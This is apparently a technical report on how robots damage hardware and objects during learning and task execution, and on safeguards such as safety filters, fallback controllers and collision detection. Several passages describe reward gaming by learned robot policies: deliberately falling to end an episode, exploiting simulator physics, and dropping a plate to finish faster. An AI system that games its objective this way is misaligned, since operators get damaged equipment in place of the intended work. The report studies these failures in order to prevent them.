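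Kyle Morgenstein, a robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, warned in a webinar for the robot maker Humanoid that when penalties outweigh rewards, a robot will learn to end the attempt early if it can. For example, if every second of walking or standing loses a point and a fall ends the attempt, falling immediately gives a higher total than standing still. Morgenstein recommends a bonus for each moment that the robot stays up, large enough to keep the total positive at the start of training.

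### Simulator exploits

A *simulator exploit* is a behaviour that earns a high reward only because the simulator gets the physics wrong. In early experiments with the simulated Open Ant, the policy learned to jitter the robot's feet rapidly. This made the simulated feet slide forward, which earned a high reward for speed, but the real robot could not move forward in this way.

Lupu and colleagues traced the problem to how the simulator handled contact between the feet and the ground. They adjusted the softness and damping of the contacts, then sent rapid commands to the motors to see whether the robot still slid. They also made the simulated motors respond more slowly, because stiff, instant responses had produced jerky movements. The paper doesn't report that jittering broke anything, but jittering involves rapid changes of direction, which are hard on gears, as they were on Leo's.

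ANYmal's simulator had a similar flaw. It represented terrain as a grid of heights, so the vertical faces of stairs were slightly slanted. The policy learned to use the slant and then performed poorly on real stairs. Miki and colleagues solved this by building the simulated stairs out of boxes.

Even without an obvious exploit, a high score in simulation does not reliably predict performance on hardware. Lupu and colleagues selected policies with a range of simulated speeds and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All walked in the right direction, but the best policy in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. Developers who want the best policy therefore have to test several on a real robot, which brings back some of the wear they avoided by training in simulation.

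Training on hardware rules out simulator exploits, but it doesn't fix a reward that lacks a needed penalty. Problems can also arise when the policy lacks information. Morgenstein described robots that had to reach a goal area before time ran out and learned to throw their bodies into it. Once developers gave the policy a countdown clock, the robots could learn to walk when there was time.

### Current practice with humanoid robots

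Developers of humanoid robots still rely on weighted penalties. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) lists a walking reward with two terms for following commands and two penalties, for torque and body rocking. The torque penalty is 0.000004 times the square of the torque. A robot would lose 0.01 points for a joint that exerts 50 newton-metres, but could gain up to 1.2 points for matching the commanded forward speed.

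Morgenstein says penalties this small can still matter if training lasts long enough. The policy first learns whatever earns the large task rewards, and its movements often look rough at that stage. Many researchers stop training when the total reward levels off. Morgenstein recommends training for two to five times longer, because the small penalties keep smoothing the movements after the total has almost stopped changing. On this account, a robot whose reward contains the right terms may still be hard on its hardware because its developers stopped training too soon.

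A penalty on motor torque may also miss the kind of damage the football-playing robots suffered. Their gears broke from shocks that came through the foot, and a robot can land hard while its motors do little work.

Morgenstein's most important piece of advice is *system identification*, which means measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator to match. For example, *Booster Lab* (2026) measured how much torque the motors of the Booster T1, a humanoid robot, can deliver at different speeds. It used the results to set limits in the simulator, such as 45 newton-metres for the joint that swings the leg forward. A policy trained under these limits can't learn to rely on strength that the real motors lack.

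*Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) describes a less strict way to teach a robot to get up after a fall. Training takes place in a simulator, where excessive torque can't damage hardware, and starts with torque limits ten times those of the real robot. This lets the policy discover techniques such as pushing itself up with its hands. The limits then shrink to their real values, and the joints lose the outer tenth of their range.

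These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. *AGILE* (2026) reports two main kinds of failure while developing skills for humanoid robots: a mismatch between the simulator and the real motors and contacts, and "overly aggressive policies" whose movements the real motors could not follow. The researchers dealt with both by varying the simulated conditions and penalising rough movements, and all five of their skills then worked on real hardware. They judged success by whether the robot completed its task stably, so the results don't show how much the parts wore.

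### Do penalties only patch breakages that have already happened?

One objection to penalty terms is that developers add them after something breaks, so they protect only against failures that have already happened. The footballers' history supports this. Developers added the knee penalty after knee gears broke and the upright reward after falls, but neither addressed the hip joints, which kept working loose. There is no evidence that the knee penalty made the hips worse, but when only one joint is penalized, training can shift the load to another.

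Developers can anticipate some breakages from a robot's design, before any part breaks. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that takes over when a humanoid robot is about to fall. They weighted each body part by its replacement cost and importance, from 0.5 for the torso and thighs to 1,000 for the head and hands, and the policy learned to fall on the sturdier parts. On a Unitree G1, it reduced peak contact forces by 68.3% compared with unprotected falls and eliminated 99.3% of collisions with fragile parts. Similarly, *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a penalty intended for torques above 95% of a motor's maximum, which developers can find in a specification.

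But this kind of foresight still depends on experience. Meng and colleagues based their simulated falls on six causes they had identified in hardware experiments, such as slipping, tripping and delayed commands. A fall with another cause could start from a position that the policy never encountered in training. More general damage models cover more kinds of harm, but still only those their designers thought of.

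Learning from breakages is reasonable when they are cheap and easy to repair. A broken leg on the Open Ant took ten minutes to repair. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) describes a lightweight two-legged robot that fell 38 times, sometimes on concrete. The only hardware failures came from loose screws and glue, and the researchers could usually restart the robot within five seconds. With such a robot, a few days of testing can reveal faults that nobody would have predicted, and each one can lead to a better reward or a stronger part.

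The method works less well when the hardware is expensive. *ASAP* (2025) reports that agile movements overheated the motors of Unitree G1 humanoids, and that two of the robots "were broken to some extent" during the experiments. This limited how many movements, and how many kinds, the researchers could safely record on real robots. They needed those recordings to correct their simulator, which could have made the policies more realistic. They suggest that future policies should account for damage from the start.

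Adding a penalty after a part breaks also fails when damage builds up slowly. A gear can carry a growing fatigue crack through weeks of successful tests. If a company installs the same policy on a thousand robots during those weeks, all thousand will have worn gears by the time the first one breaks. A new penalty can protect the replacement gears but can't repair the worn ones. Until the new policy is ready, the company needs limits outside the policy to reduce the load on the gears.

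## How is damage measured, and how often do robots cause it while completing a task?

Researchers mostly measure damage in simulation, by comparing the forces on each object with a limit it should withstand. Robots in these tests often finish a task but break something along the way. The share of successful runs that count as unsafe ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the task, the policy and the limits the researchers chose.

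Most of the policies in these tests are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually train them to imitate recorded demonstrations, an objective that doesn't include contact force unless someone adds it.

### What a success rate leaves out

A standard robot benchmark checks whether the robot reached a goal, such as opening a door, in time. Common simulators also treat objects as rigid bodies, which can't crack or dent. *ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy can therefore get the same score whether it holds an egg gently or crushes it.

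In robot navigation, a run can also count as a success despite a collision, because many simulators let a robot slide along an obstacle after hitting it. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham (2026) added a guard against collisions to several navigation policies. With sliding allowed, the guard left the success rate unchanged but raised the share of collision-free successes by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points.

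A safety rate on its own can also mislead, because a robot can avoid causing damage by doing nothing. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that had no training for the test tasks. Between 78% and 83% of their runs were safe, but the models completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. In half to four-fifths of the safe runs, the robot never touched a relevant object.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) avoids both problems by sorting runs into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. The most useful single measure is *safe completion*, the share of runs in which the robot finishes the task without causing damage above a stated threshold.

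### Health points in OopsieVerse

In OopsieVerse, Balaji and colleagues give each object, and the robot itself, a health value that starts at 100 and can fall to 0. An object with several parts has the health of its most damaged part. At every step, the simulation calculates the new damage and subtracts it.

For mechanical damage, the simulation splits the contact forces on a part into two components. *F*∥ acts along the direction in which the part is accelerating, and *F*⊥ acts at right angles to it. An impact changes the part's motion and mostly adds to *F*∥, while squeezing a part that can't move away mostly adds to *F*⊥. The damage in each step is then:

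load = *α* × *F*∥ + *β* × *F*⊥

damage = *Λ* × max(load − *E*, 0)

The weights *α* and *β* set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force. *E* is the load the object can bear without damage, and *Λ* sets how quickly damage grows when the load exceeds *E*.

For a plate, Balaji and colleagues use *α* = 1, *β* = 0.5, *E* = 50 and *Λ* = 10. Suppose a robot puts the plate down slightly too hard, so that for one step *F*∥ is 40 newtons and *F*⊥ is 22. The load is 40 + 0.5 × 22 = 51, which is 1 above the threshold, so the damage is 10 and the plate's health falls to 90. The task succeeds because the plate is in the right place, but it is not a safe completion because the researchers' training experiments require every object's health to stay above 95.

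If the same contact lasted ten steps, it would destroy the plate. A water glass has the same threshold but a *Λ* of 100, so the same contact would break it in a single step.

Heat and liquid damage follow the same pattern. A laptop tolerates 20 simulated water particles, and each additional particle removes 5 health points per step, so 40 particles ruin it in one step.

### How often GR00T caused damage

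Balaji and colleagues used this system to test GR00T, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, without training it for the test tasks. In this test, they used a stricter definition of safe completion that excluded any run with damage.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
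| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% |

The researchers report 30 runs per task, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 runs. If there were 25 runs, GR00T opened the microwave door 23 times, but only once without damage. With so few runs, the individual rates are imprecise, and the true rate of safe completion for the single door could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 52%. But the gap between GR00T's 23 microwave door openings and its one damage-free opening is too large to be explained by chance.

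Failed runs can also cause damage. When GR00T was tasked with moving an item from the counter to the microwave, all its successful runs were safe, but average health across all runs was only 29. If the successful runs kept full health, the failed ones averaged about 12.

GR00T had not trained on these tasks, so some of the damage may come from running it outside its operating range. Its results don't show that a misspecified objective caused the damage. An older model, π0, did worse on the four tasks that Balaji and colleagues tested both models on in one of the simulators. It completed 17.5% of its runs and none of them safely, compared with 73% and 18% for GR00T.

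Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the objective more clearly. A simulated robot held a plate above a counter and had to learn to put it on a target. The reward increased as the plate got closer to the target, with a bonus for success. The robot learned to drop the plate because that closed the distance quickly, and almost none of its runs were safe. When the researchers subtracted damage from the reward, the robot completed the task safely in more than 80% of runs.

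### Training robots to cause less damage

Damage scores can improve training data as well as rewards. Balaji and colleagues showed live health bars to people remotely controlling a simulated robot to record demonstrations. The bars revealed damage that the camera didn't show, such as a bottle falling behind furniture. They also tried filtering existing demonstrations, removing either every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95 or only the moments just before damage.

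Both methods substantially raised the rate of safe completion across five tasks. Without them, a policy trained on unfiltered demonstrations wiped a countertop successfully in every run, but safely in only 35%.

A damage penalty works like the hand-made penalties for knee torque or contact, but the same formula covers many objects and tasks. Further training with the penalty raised the rate of safe completion from 20% to 100% on a task of moving a cup of water, but only from 13% to 33% on a task of shelving a cereal box among fragile bottles and glasses. The shelving experiment left the original policy unchanged and trained a second network to choose the random noise from which the policy generates its movements. The second network could only select among movements the policy could already generate, which may explain the smaller gain.

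Penalties can also target stress inside soft objects. In *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects*, Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025) reduced that stress by 36.5% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their policy then handled tofu on a real robot without further training.

Balaji and colleagues also tested filtering on a real Franka arm, which shelved a cereal box and poured water near a laptop. They ran two policies for ten trials per task. The policy trained on unfiltered demonstrations, which were recorded without health bars, toppled fragile objects, spilled water on the laptop or did something else unsafe in 75% of its 20 trials. The policy trained on filtered demonstrations did so in 15%. Safe completion rose from 5% to 65% with filtering, while overall completion barely changed.

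A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few trials. However, both policies received the objects' positions instead of having to find them with a camera, so the test was easier than work in a real kitchen.

### How realistic are the damage limits?

The damage parameters in OopsieVerse (Balaji et al.) are set by hand, and some look arbitrary. A wine bottle has a threshold of 50, while a beer bottle and a wineglass both have a threshold of 15. OopsieVerse describes its formulas as approximations and lets users change the values. All 32 of its tasks are household ones, so the results provide little evidence about damage to machine tools or other industrial equipment.

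Park and colleagues replaced hand-set limits with limits calculated from published material properties. After each simulated run, their software calculates the smallest force that would damage the object at the points where the gripper touched it. The location matters because some objects, such as a thin plastic cup, are much easier to dent in some places than in others.

Models still often caused damage while completing the task. On one of the two test platforms, ten models completed the task in an average of 48.3% of runs with the more delicate objects, but did so without damage in only 13.5%. They moved an egg successfully in 45% of runs, but without damage in only 0.8%.

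The egg result depends on a strict definition of damage, which counts the first crack on the inside of the shell. That crack appears at a median force of about 5 newtons on each side. American grading rules also downgrade eggs with hairline cracks. But half-shells in laboratory tests broke only at about 35 to 50 newtons, and the median force in damaging runs was at most six times the threshold, or roughly 30 newtons, so many of the eggs counted as damaged would probably have looked intact. For soft foods and thin containers, the researchers allowed some permanent deformation before counting damage.

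Park and colleagues also found a plausible cause in the models' gripper commands, which clustered near fully open and fully closed and differed little between an egg and a walnut. Training data often labels the gripper only as open or closed, so the models have no examples of a half-closed grip for a fragile object.

When the researchers retrained one model with labels suited to each object, safe completion rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, but overall completion fell from 70.8% to 38.9%. The retrained model could move a boiled potato without crushing it, which the original never did, but it still had no safe runs with the egg. It was trained on less data and in a different way, so the new labels may not explain the whole change. The method covers only gripping, so it misses damage from drops and collisions.

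*FORGE-plus* (2026) covers an industrial task in which a robot fits gears together. Each simulated part has a breaking force that varies between runs and is hidden from the policy. In one test, the researchers capped the commanded force just below the part's actual breaking force, but half the fragile parts still broke because the force at contact overshot the command. A damage measure therefore has to use contact forces rather than commanded forces. The best policy, however, fitted a fragile plastic gear in all 256 attempts without breaking one.

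### Do newer and more capable models cause less damage?

Newer models complete more tasks, but there is little sign that they do so more safely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 policies in simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks. A run was unsafe if the robot exceeded any limit that applied to the task, such as 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement by an object it should have left alone, or a 15-degree tilt of something it was carrying.

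Fifteen of the eighteen tabletop policies completed more than 90% of their runs, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of *successful* runs were unsafe. Among five kitchen policies tested from the same starting conditions, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. The most successful policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, also had the most unsafe successes.

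The share of successes that were unsafe shows no clear trend across recent versions of GR00T. In the kitchen, it was 56% for N1.5 and 46% for N1.6. On the tabletop, it was 21% for N1.6 and 25% for the newer N1.7.

These figures overstate damage because they count harmless events, such as nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres. The force limit comes from a standard for contact between robots and people, which is a poor guide to what a cupboard can withstand. Raising the limit to 500 newtons reduced the average share of kitchen successes counted as unsafe from 46% to 26%, and lowering it to 100 newtons increased that share to 71%. Most force violations lasted no more than a fifth of a second, and the simulator calculates such short peaks imprecisely.

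When robots moved an item from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy exceeded a limit. Either the task requires hard contact and the limit is wrong for it, or none of the policies has learned a gentler way.

Fan and colleagues also used their scores to train the model π0.5. They paired its successful runs that began from the same position, one safe and one unsafe, and trained the model to prefer the safe one. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while success fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. Training only on safe successes helped less, raising the share of safe runs to 88.0% at best. This kind of filtering had a much larger effect in OopsieVerse, perhaps because the policies there had far more unsafe behaviour to remove.

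### Do simulated damage rates match real ones?

Peng and colleagues compared simulated and real runs. Their safety rules forbid actions such as toppling or dropping objects. In simulation, models they had trained for the tasks broke a rule in 6% to 21% of successful runs. The researchers then ran three of these models on a real Franka arm in scenes that approximately matched the simulation, with 30 runs for each of twelve combinations of model, task and conditions.

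Simulation predicted success well but safety violations poorly. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. For safe completion it was 0.88, and the simulation ranked the three models in the correct order in every setting. For the rate of safety violations, the correlation was only 0.09.

Simulation and the real arm differed most when the robots had to pick an object out of crowded tableware after the researchers had moved the objects or changed the target's appearance. None of the three models broke a safety rule in 30 simulated runs, but on the real arm they did so in 17, 20 and 16 runs.

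Some of this discrepancy may come from how the runs were measured. An operator judged the real runs by eye, while software checked the simulated ones, and the scenes didn't match exactly. Fan and colleagues also judged real runs from video, in a small trial with a low-cost arm. Four of the trial's 26 successful runs were unsafe, all because the object slipped or fell before the arm was due to release it. Neither trial measured contact forces, so hidden damage such as a hairline crack would not have counted.

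For now, developers can use simulation to choose the safer of two policies, but they have to run the chosen policy on a real robot to estimate how much damage it will cause.

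## What stops a robot command that would break something?

Developers can also protect equipment with safeguards outside the policy. Some limit or change a command before the robot touches anything, and others react to contact. None of them uses the reward, so they can prevent damage that the reward doesn't account for. But most protect only against dangers that someone can express as a measurable quantity, such as a distance or a torque. The table lists them roughly in the order they act.

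| Safeguard | When it acts | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Command limits | On every command | The limits suit the task and the surroundings |
| Safety filter | Before contact | The robot knows where objects are and moves as commanded |
| Fallback controller | When the robot leaves a safe region | The fallback can still recover from there |
| Compliant control | During contact | The first blow is harmless |
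| Collision detection | Just after contact | The software can predict the arm's normal torques |
| Protective stop | When the robot crosses a monitored limit | Stopping does less damage than continuing |
| Mechanical fuse | When a load exceeds a set value | The fuse gives way before anything else does |

### Limits on position, speed and torque

The simplest safeguard is a fixed range for each command. A position limit keeps an arm out of part of its workspace. A speed limit reduces the energy of a collision, which quadruples when the speed doubles. A torque limit caps how hard a joint can push. For example, a joint limited to 10 newton-metres can press a tool half a metre from the joint against a fixture with a steady force of at most 20 newtons. A moving arm can hit harder because it also has momentum.

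*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits used while training two real robot arms. When a Franka arm learned to insert a plug, its hand could move 3 cm to either side of its starting point, 1 cm up and 16 cm down, and turn by about half a degree. A single command could move it about 1 cm along each axis. These limits kept the hand away from most of the laboratory, but it could still reach the socket about 15 cm away, which the plug had to touch.

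Fixed limits also have to suit every moment of a task. A speed limit low enough to be safe next to a fixture slows the robot needlessly in open space, but raising it to an efficient speed for open space would make movement near the fixture dangerous.

### How a safety filter works

A *safety filter* checks each command against the robot's current surroundings and replaces any unsafe command with the closest safe one. Most of the recent filters for vision-language-action models use a *control barrier function*, whose value *h* measures the safety margin. The robot is in the safe region when *h* is positive and at the edge of that region when *h* = 0. To prevent collisions, *h* can be the distance to an obstacle minus a required gap.

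At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, which Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, write in essentially this form:

choose the command *u* that minimises |*u* − *u*policy|²

so that the rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

Here *u*policy is the policy's command, and *α* is a constant that the developers choose. The second line lets the margin shrink no faster than *α* times its current size.

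Suppose an arm is 0.15 m from a fixture, the required gap is 0.05 m and *α* is 2 per second. The margin *h* is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 m, so it may shrink by at most 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 m per second. If the policy commands the arm to approach at 0.5 m/s, the filter cuts the speed to 0.2 m/s. The cap depends on the distance:

| Distance to fixture | Margin *h* | Highest approach speed | Result of a 0.5 m/s command |
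|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.25 m | 0.5 m/s | No change |
| 0.15 m | 0.10 m | 0.2 m/s | Cut to 0.2 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s | Cut to 0.1 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0 | 0 | The approach stops |

An arm that always approaches at the highest permitted speed slows continuously as it nears the fixture. Starting 0.15 m from the fixture, it is about 0.064 m away after one second and 0.052 m away after two, and it never gets closer than 0.05 m.

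The filter changes only the dangerous part of a command. If the policy also commands sideways motion at 0.3 m/s, parallel to the fixture's surface, the closest safe command keeps that sideways speed and reduces only the speed toward the fixture. The filter does not change a command to move away from the fixture.

With a larger multiple, the filter interferes less but the arm has to brake harder. *VLSA* (2025), whose filter much of the later work builds on, uses a multiple of 10. At that value, the arm in the example could keep its full 0.5 m/s until it was 0.10 m from the fixture. An arm travelling at the cap has to decelerate at *α* times its speed. At 0.5 m/s, that is 1 m/s² for a multiple of 2 and 5 m/s² for a multiple of 10. If the motors can't brake that hard, the arm will overshoot even though every command was within the cap.

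The filter needs an extra term for moving obstacles. If the fixture in the example were on a cart moving towards the arm at 0.3 m/s, the margin would shrink too fast even if the arm stood still, so the filter would have to make the arm retreat at 0.1 m/s. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, include such a term in their filter, but note that an obstacle can still approach too fast for the robot to avoid.

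A filter also needs a separate condition for each part of the robot that could hit something. The filter in *VLSA* guards only the hand. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, encloses the hand, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids. In simulation, guarding the wrist and forearm too reduced collisions with a stationary object from 31% to 25% of runs. Wilkinson and colleagues cover the whole arm with sample points and add more for whatever the robot is holding. Removing the points on the held object lowered the share of collision-free simulated runs from 91% to 77%.

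A filter of this kind provably keeps the robot in the safe region under ideal conditions. Agarwal lists the conditions for a stationary hazard: the robot starts in the safe region, the filter has exact positions and shapes, the robot moves as the model predicts, and a safe command always exists. Real robots don't fully meet these conditions. If no safe command exists, Agarwal's filter lets the policy's original command through and records the event. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that makes an emergency stop instead. Stopping is usually the better default for protecting equipment, at least on an arm fixed to a table.

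### Filters on real robots

Huang and colleagues tested how much a filter reduces the number of tasks a robot completes. A real Franka arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in its direct path. They ran two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, 20 times in each condition. The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it. The table shows how often the arm completed the task, whether or not it hit the obstacle.

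| Model and task | No filter | Filter | Filter and varied demonstrations | Filter and avoidance demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

With ordinary training data, the filter almost eliminated π0.5's successes. It had less effect on GR00T, and the small rise on the sponge task was a difference of one run. Every success without the filter had involved a collision, so safe completion still rose in all four cases, from zero to between 5% and 40%.

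The successes disappeared because the policy's training demonstrations had all followed the direct path. When the filter forced the arm around an obstacle, the policy received camera images and joint positions unlike any in its training data, and often failed to return to the task. *VLSA* reports the same problem when a filter forced arms unusually high above the table.

Huang and colleagues largely solved this by changing the demonstrations. One set, the varied demonstrations, contained curved and offset paths without obstacles in the way. Another, the avoidance demonstrations, showed the arm passing above, to the left or to the right of an obstacle. Each set replaced the same number of ordinary demonstrations, so the gain came from variety rather than extra data. The filter was still necessary, because without it on the sponge task, π0.5 with varied demonstrations avoided collisions in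 only 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. With avoidance demonstrations, the rates were 65% and 35%.

The filter interfered less with the task in Agarwal's hardware test, but it also gave less protection. A small SO-101 arm ran π0.5 on four placement tasks while someone carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it. It completed 13 placements without the filter and 11 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

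Two other groups demonstrated filters on real arms without publishing success rates. Wilkinson and colleagues had a Franka arm pick up a banana from a cluttered table. The policy completed the task with and without the filter, but hit several objects when unfiltered and had no collisions when filtered. In a longer demonstration, the arm moved the banana twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. *VLSA* describes a similar difference between filtered and unfiltered runs on two tasks.

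Filters can also increase task success, because a robot that knocks things over often blocks its own way. In *VLSA*'s simulations, the filter raised π0.5's success rate from 58% to 68%. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 49% to 56% overall but fell from 50% to 39% on a group of tasks with varied target objects. The policy sometimes kept reaching for an object that the filter would not let it touch.

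### Sensing errors and dangers that are hard to measure

A filter can only keep a robot away from the position its sensors report for an obstacle. In one of Agarwal's simulated tests, an object moved 30 cm during the run. The robot disturbed it in 46% of runs without a filter, 30% with a filter that used only the object's initial position, and 22% with a filter that tracked it by camera. The tracking error was about 5 cm, enough to use up the required gap in the worked example.

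Even when the robot was given the object's true shape and motion, it disturbed the object in 18% of runs. The filter left the elbow and upper arm unguarded and only approximated how the other parts move, which may explain some of these collisions.

The software also has to protect the right object. Agarwal's system uses a vision-language model to identify the hazard, and in 6 of 624 simulated runs the system guarded the wrong object. *VLSA* attributes most of its remaining collisions to perception errors, such as misidentifying obstacles or underestimating their size. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), filters given objects' true positions let the robot complete its task more often than filters working from camera images, with similar or fewer collisions.

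An interviewee in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* points out that a rule against touching anything makes little sense for a humanoid robot, whose main purpose is to touch things. Developers therefore make exceptions for contact that the task requires. Wilkinson and colleagues remove the target object from the filter's map of obstacles. *ProbeAct* (2026) describes a filter that is active before the robot grasps an object but switches off while the robot grasps and carries it.

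These exceptions leave some of the most delicate tasks unprotected. Once the filter allows the gripper to touch an egg, a margin based on distance can't prevent the gripper from crushing it. Developers could base the margin on force instead, but they would need to know how much force the egg can withstand and measure the force quickly enough to react.

Some dangers are hard to express as a formula. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tests a filter that learns its margin from examples, using a real robot that has to lift an open bag without spilling its contents. The filter reduced spills and increased successful lifts from two of three starting conditions, and preserved the success rate from the third. Simpler filters also reduced spills in the two difficult conditions, but they more often left the bag on the table. A margin learned from examples may be wrong in situations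 unlike them.

Gradual wear, like that in the robot Leo's gearboxes, is harder to prevent by checking one command at a time. A filter would need a running estimate of accumulated damage as well as the current position and speed.

### Switching to a fallback controller

A robot can switch to a different controller instead of correcting individual commands. A monitor checks whether the robot is still in a safe region, for example standing nearly upright. If the robot leaves that region, a simpler controller takes over, brings it back and then returns control to the policy. The switch has to happen while the simpler controller can still recover. If it can recover from a lean of 20 degrees but not 25, switching at 25 degrees is too late.

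*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to reduce falls during training. The experiments were all in simulation, with two standard test robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, and a model of the four-legged Unitree Go1. The height and tilt of the body defined the safe region, which grew as training progressed.

| Simulated robot | Falls with ordinary training | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction after counting the fallback's own training |
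|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column matters because the fallback controllers were also neural networks that learned by trial and error. The benefit is much smaller for a team that has to train a fallback on the same hardware than for one that already has a reliable fallback. Even 830 falls would be a lot for a physical robot.

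A fallback can also interfere with learning. If the training algorithm treats the fallback's actions as the policy's own, the policy gets credit for rescues it did not perform. SafeExplorer therefore excludes the fallback's steps when it uses rewards to update the policy. A separate term teaches the policy to imitate the fallback's successful rescues. In tests on Ant, where the fallback often failed, versions of two earlier methods that handle the fallback's steps differently both caused more falls than training without any fallback.

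The fallback controller has to work well. In tests on a simulated two-legged walker, training with poor fallback controllers led to about three times as many falls as ordinary training and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a fallback succeeds before using it in training. They also keep the fallback in place after training, because the trained Go1 policy still needed it about 5% of the time.

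Liu and colleagues used a simpler rule on real arms, based on a single human demonstration of each task. If the hand strayed more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, motion-planning software usually moved it back. If the hand got stuck near the target, the software returned it to a safe point and replayed part of the demonstration. The arms learned six tasks, such as inserting plugs and opening a drawer, in 8 to 45 minutes each. They then succeeded in all 50 test runs of each task without the interventions.

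The 2 cm threshold was a compromise between 0.5 cm, at which the software intervened so often that the policy could hardly explore, and 4 cm, at which it intervened too rarely to help. Returning to the path also worked badly without the routine for freeing a stuck hand, because the path could lead the hand into positions where it jammed. The rule depends on the demonstrated path still being clear. Liu and colleagues measured success and training time rather than damage, so their results don't show how many breakages the rule prevented.

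### Yielding to contact and detecting it

*Compliant control* makes a robot arm behave like a spring, pushing with a force proportional to the distance between its actual position and its target. An ordinary position controller pushes harder and harder until the arm reaches its target. Suppose the policy sets a target 2 cm below the surface of a table. A compliant arm presses down with 4 newtons if its stiffness is set to 200 newtons per metre, and with 200 newtons if it is set to 10,000 newtons per metre.

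The drawback is that compliance makes an arm less precise. An unexpected force of 5 newtons would move the softer arm 2.5 cm but the stiffer one only half a millimetre. Compliance also does little to soften the initial impact of a collision, which depends mainly on the arm's speed and mass. It is therefore most useful for slow work such as inserting a plug, especially with a position limit. If the target position can't be more than 1 cm past the socket and the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, the steady force doesn't exceed 10 newtons.

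*Collision detection* compares the torque a joint should need with the torque it actually uses. Software can calculate the expected torque from the arm's mass, position and movement. If a joint should need 12 newton-metres but its sensor measures 18, something outside the robot is probably causing the difference. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) describes a common version that compares the robot's actual momentum with the momentum its model predicts. The two should match when nothing is touching the robot.

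The measured torque at a joint never exactly matches the predicted torque, because models are imperfect and sensors are noisy, so the software reports a collision only when the gap exceeds a threshold. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) explains that developers typically choose the threshold by recording the gap while the robot moves freely. If the gap reaches 3 newton-metres without contact, a threshold of 4 avoids most false alarms but misses light touches. A steady push of just under 8 newtons, half a metre from the joint, would go unnoticed but could tip over many glasses.

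Detecting contact faster involves a similar trade-off. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) notes that tuning a detector for better performance can make it less robust, in extreme cases causing false alarms that interrupt work. The paper's method adds motion sensors to reduce this trade-off.

A detector can also estimate where the contact happened, because a push on the forearm, for example, loads the elbow and shoulder but not the wrist. *Multi-layered Safety of Redundant Robot Manipulators via Task-oriented Planning and Control* (2024) applies this by finding the joint farthest from the base whose estimated external torque exceeds the threshold.

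All these methods react after contact. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels another centimetre in 20 milliseconds, so a detector that takes that long to react can protect a gearbox or a steel fixture but probably not an egg. The detector also needs different thresholds, or has to be paused, when contact is part of the task.

### Stopping the robot

A *protective stop* automatically halts the robot when it crosses a monitored limit, such as a maximum speed or contact force. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, summarises them.

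| Category | What the system does | Fenced arm | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts motor power immediately | Brakes stop the joints, but the arm may leave its path | Usually falls |
| 1 | Brings the robot to a controlled halt, then cuts power | Halts on its path, and the brakes then hold it | Can fall when the power goes, unless it has first sat or lain down |
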